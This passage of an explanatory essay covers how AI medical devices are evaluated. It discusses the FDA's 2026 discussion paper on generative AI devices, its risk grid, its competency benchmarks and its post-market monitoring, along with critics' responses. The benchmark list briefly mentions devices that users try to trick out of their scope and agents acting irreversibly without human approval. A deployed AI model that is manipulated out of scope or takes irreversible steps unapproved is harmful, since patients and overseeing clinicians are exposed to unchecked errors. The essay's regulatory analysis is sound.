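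The most durable findings from a long trial are probably those about the setting where a product is used, because they can still hold after the product changes. LungIMPACT found that patients waited just as long for a CT scan when AI software got their X-rays to radiologists sooner. A more accurate version of the software wouldn't create more CT appointments, so the finding should hold until the hospitals change.

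Accuracy figures apply only to the version tested, but the company can get new ones overnight by running the new version on stored images. That test may also be enough to show that a trial's result still applies. If a new version of MASAI's software gave its top score to nearly the same women, radiologists would have read nearly the same exams twice and probably wouldn't have missed many more cancers. If the new version moved a third of the cancers out of that group, MASAI would no longer be good evidence for it.

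A clean safety record is harder to carry over from one version to the next. Suppose a product has 100,000 uses a month, the company replaces it every month, and no version ever causes a certain harm. By the rule of three, the company can exclude a rate above about 1 in 33,000 uses for the current version. Even after ten years, it could not lower that limit unless it had good reason to think the versions shared the same faults and safeguards.

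Old tests also can't reveal new abilities they don't measure. This is a minor problem for the lung tool, which will only ever score X-rays. For a frontier model, new abilities are the main reason to release an update, so the developer has to look for them each time and repeat the old tests.

### The FDA's discussion paper

Device regulators face the problem of open-ended requests with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. A spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, but none with generative AI. Some are in development, including tools from Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners that interpret chest X-rays and draft the report. The agency has given these tools "breakthrough" status.

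On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance, on how it might regulate such products. The web page for FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the agency isn't proposing to change policy or telling companies what evidence to submit. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be years away, since the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later. However, the FDA authorised the first change control plans in 2020, so companies may learn what it wants from individual decisions long before it writes a rule.

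The FDA is considering a new approach because "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for ordinary testing on a representative sample (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

The paper begins with a grid for judging risk. One axis measures how independently the software acts, and has four positions, which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes:

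| What the software does | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing anyone to act | A risk score for a future heart problem |
| Directs someone to act | Strong advice to seek emergency care |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | An order for treatment that a doctor has to approve |
| Acts by itself | A prescription that no doctor checks |

The other axis measures how bad it would be to rely on a wrong output. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks lower than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the software acts with the same independence in both cases. Advice can also rank high. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, contrasts the FDA's low-risk example of recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy with its high-risk example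 of telling a diabetic how to adjust their insulin.

The FDA would judge the substance of the advice, so adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower the risk. The agency would also assess conversations over several turns, because a chatbot that starts with general information may end by telling the user what to do. Software for patients might be ranked as riskier than the same software for doctors, since patients are less able to spot a mistake. A device that sent everybody to the emergency department would also fail.

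### Exams and supervised practice

The FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach to testing software before sale. It would be similar to how medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. They set exams and then supervise the doctor's practice, rather than testing the doctor on every patient he or she might meet.

The exams are benchmarks, which are reusable tests that involve no patients. The FDA lists ten elements, and a company would use those that fit its device:

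- Three concern safety. The device should recognise emergencies, stay within its scope even when users try to trick it, and admit uncertainty.
- Four concern clinical skill, from medical knowledge and asking the right questions to calculating doses and communicating clearly.
- Two concern consistency, across rewordings of the same question and across groups of patients.
- One is for agents, which should notice when a tool has failed and get a human's approval before doing anything irreversible.

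The company would set its methods and pass marks beforehand. Whoever marks the answers would have to be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model, even if the marker were itself a language model. For questions with no single right answer, the standard might be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of the median clinician. A device that matched the median doctor would be better than half of them, but it might make mistakes that no doctor makes, which an average score would not reveal.

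The second part, clinical confirmation, takes the place of supervised practice. It has five forms, in rising order of rigour:

| Form | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device answers stored questions or cases from real patients | How people respond to its answers |
| Shadow deployment | It runs on live cases, with its output hidden | The same |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors consult it | Symptoms that real patients would forget to mention |
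| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge how it handled real cases | Whether patients did better |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow real patients, sometimes in a randomised trial | Very rare harms |

In Bean and colleagues' experiment, the chatbots' high exam scores didn't guarantee good results for users, which is a strong argument against relying on benchmarks alone. Simulated patients also did much better than real people. A well-rehearsed actor could too, which is a reason to be careful about using actors in evaluations.

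The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device, but it would require the company to test "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", rather than the general-purpose foundation model inside it. The same foundation model could therefore pass in one product and fail in another, just as the same mammogram program needs different evidence for different uses.

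### Less evidence before sale, more after

The most consequential question the FDA asks in the paper is whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitors the device more closely afterwards. The company might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift.

Innolitics strongly favours monitoring products after sale. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted.

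Some failures appear only in use, as Innolitics says, but monitoring finds a failure after it has happened to someone, and it works only if somebody does it. Most of the radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed were still checking their AI by reviewing old cases by hand. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that sellers should make sure their products keep working, but that in her experience this is "not always happening". When the FDA consulted earlier on monitoring AI devices, patients asked for stronger reporting and device companies opposed new requirements, according to another MedTech Dive report. If companies got the lighter testing and then defeated the monitoring rules, patients would have less protection both before and after a product's release.

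Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has offered before to let data collected after sale fill gaps in earlier evidence but has been reluctant to do so in practice, so it may not follow through this time. A pilot programme called TEMPO already goes further by exempting some digital health companies from authorisation before sale while they collect real-world data. One of these companies, Limbic, provides therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

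The trade is easiest to defend when a wrong answer does limited damage and someone will soon notice the error. The FDA could therefore restrict the trade to the lower half of its grid.

### A model that belongs to somebody else

Many device makers will build on a foundation model that another company controls and updates. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that such an update can change a product's behaviour without any visible change to the product's own code. Anthropic's Fable 5 had a similar problem from the start, because an older model answered the requests that Fable 5's classifiers flagged. A hospital that built a device on Fable 5 might have had two models answering its patients. For 18 days in June, it would have had no access to Fable 5, so it could not have used the device as tested.

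Device makers can ask for contracts that require notice of updates or let them keep using an old version. They can also test for changes themselves. Innolitics has proposed running the same test every night.

Suppose a device gets 900 of 1,000 stored cases right one night and 880 the next. If the cases were different each night, the drop could easily be due to chance. If they were the same, the company could compare the answers case by case and might find that 30 went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. If the model hadn't changed, those 40 switches should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur on about two nights in a thousand. Rerunning the same cases is inexpensive and sensitive, but it detects only changes that affect the answers to those cases.

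The FDA suggests voluntary master files to give regulators a view of the underlying model. A developer would confidentially send the agency details such as the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and its promises to announce updates. With the developer's permission, device makers could then refer to the file without seeing it. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to a gel capsule maker giving the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug company that uses the capsule. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a file wouldn't authorise the model for any use, and that device makers would still have to prove their own products safe and effective.

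The FDA acknowledges that developers have little reason to take part. Medical devices are a small part of their business, and the file would record their model's failures. Device makers could give them a reason by refusing to build on a model without a file, but only if there were several good models to choose from.

The FDA offers less guidance on agents, meaning software that takes many steps by itself, uses outside tools and gives humans fewer chances to intervene. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asks whether such software needs extra evaluation but doesn't propose separate rules for it.

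### What the critics found missing

The agency received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The disagreement is older than the paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, thought the FDA's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways.

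Lenz makes the most basic criticism, that the FDA doesn't explain where pass marks should come from. A device maker normally derives them from a specification of what the product has to do. It is unclear how to write that specification for a product whose outputs vary and which is continually adjusted, and Lenz thinks the FDA should have dealt with this before discussing how to test. She is right, because a rule that companies must set pass marks in advance does little good if they can set them anywhere.

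Covington's lawyers found a similar gap in the grid. The FDA would demand more evidence as risk rises, but it doesn't assign a level of evidence to any part of the grid or explain how the grid relates to existing device classes. So a company could know where its product belongs on the grid and still not know whether it needs a randomised trial.

Many companies won't know where their product belongs either. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) says the framework gives no consistent basis for placing a device on either axis. Software that drafts chest X-ray reports, for example, could count as information, because a radiologist reads the draft, or as supervised action, because the draft contains a diagnosis. The Chamber also fears that companies would design their products around category boundaries instead of risks.

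The Chamber, which represents businesses including device makers and model developers, also dislikes the word "competency". It wants the FDA to test specific tasks under a defined intended use, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when to escalate. Those tasks are close to the FDA's own benchmark elements, so the two sides disagree less than their wording suggests. But the Chamber's objection to the label is reasonable, because people who hear that a device is "competent" may trust it to answer questions it was never tested on.

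The American Medical Association (AMA) also objects to treating software like a clinician. Its *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine, and AMA policy is that AI can't be licensed as a physician. The AMA wants the FDA's oversight to depend on risk, protecting patients while supporting responsible innovation. In June 2026 it adopted policies calling for transparency, audits and physician oversight wherever AI affects care or insurance decisions, as reported in Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). It also wants physicians to be full partners in setting standards and in monitoring products after sale.

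The FDA isn't proposing to license software, so there is no direct conflict. The AMA's position would matter most at the far end of the grid, where software acts without physician oversight. Physicians have a professional interest in keeping software out of that role, but they would also have to deal with its mistakes. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question whether the FDA has any authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

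### How much the clinical purpose contributes

Competency testing works well for a device that accepts open-ended requests but has a specific clinical purpose. Nobody can list every way a patient might describe chest pain, so the company has to test a sample and infer the rest. It can use the clinical purpose to decide which patients to sample, which specialists can grade the answers and which mistakes would be serious. The purpose also limits the device's scope, so answering a question outside it can count as a failure.

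A general-purpose model has no defined scope of use, only a list of requests it should refuse. Its developer could test it with exams in medicine, law and a hundred other fields and would learn a lot, but performance in one field is weak evidence of performance in another. The developer could also sample real requests from its logs, which would show how people use the model today but not what they will try after the next update. For many requests, there is also no profession that could agree on the right answer.

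Exams are also better evidence about people than about models. A doctor who can answer hard questions about bleeding in the brain will rarely get easy ones wrong. Chatbots are less consistent. Bean and colleagues found that two people who described such a bleed in similar words got opposite advice. An incompetent doctor harms only their own patients, whereas a fault in a model can affect every hospital that uses it on the same day.

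The closest thing to a generative device on the market is UpDoc's software, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics counts it as a device that uses a language model, although the health department counts no generative devices. The model talks with the patient and accepts any request, but a fixed protocol makes the medical decisions, so the FDA could clear the software through the ordinary 510(k) route.
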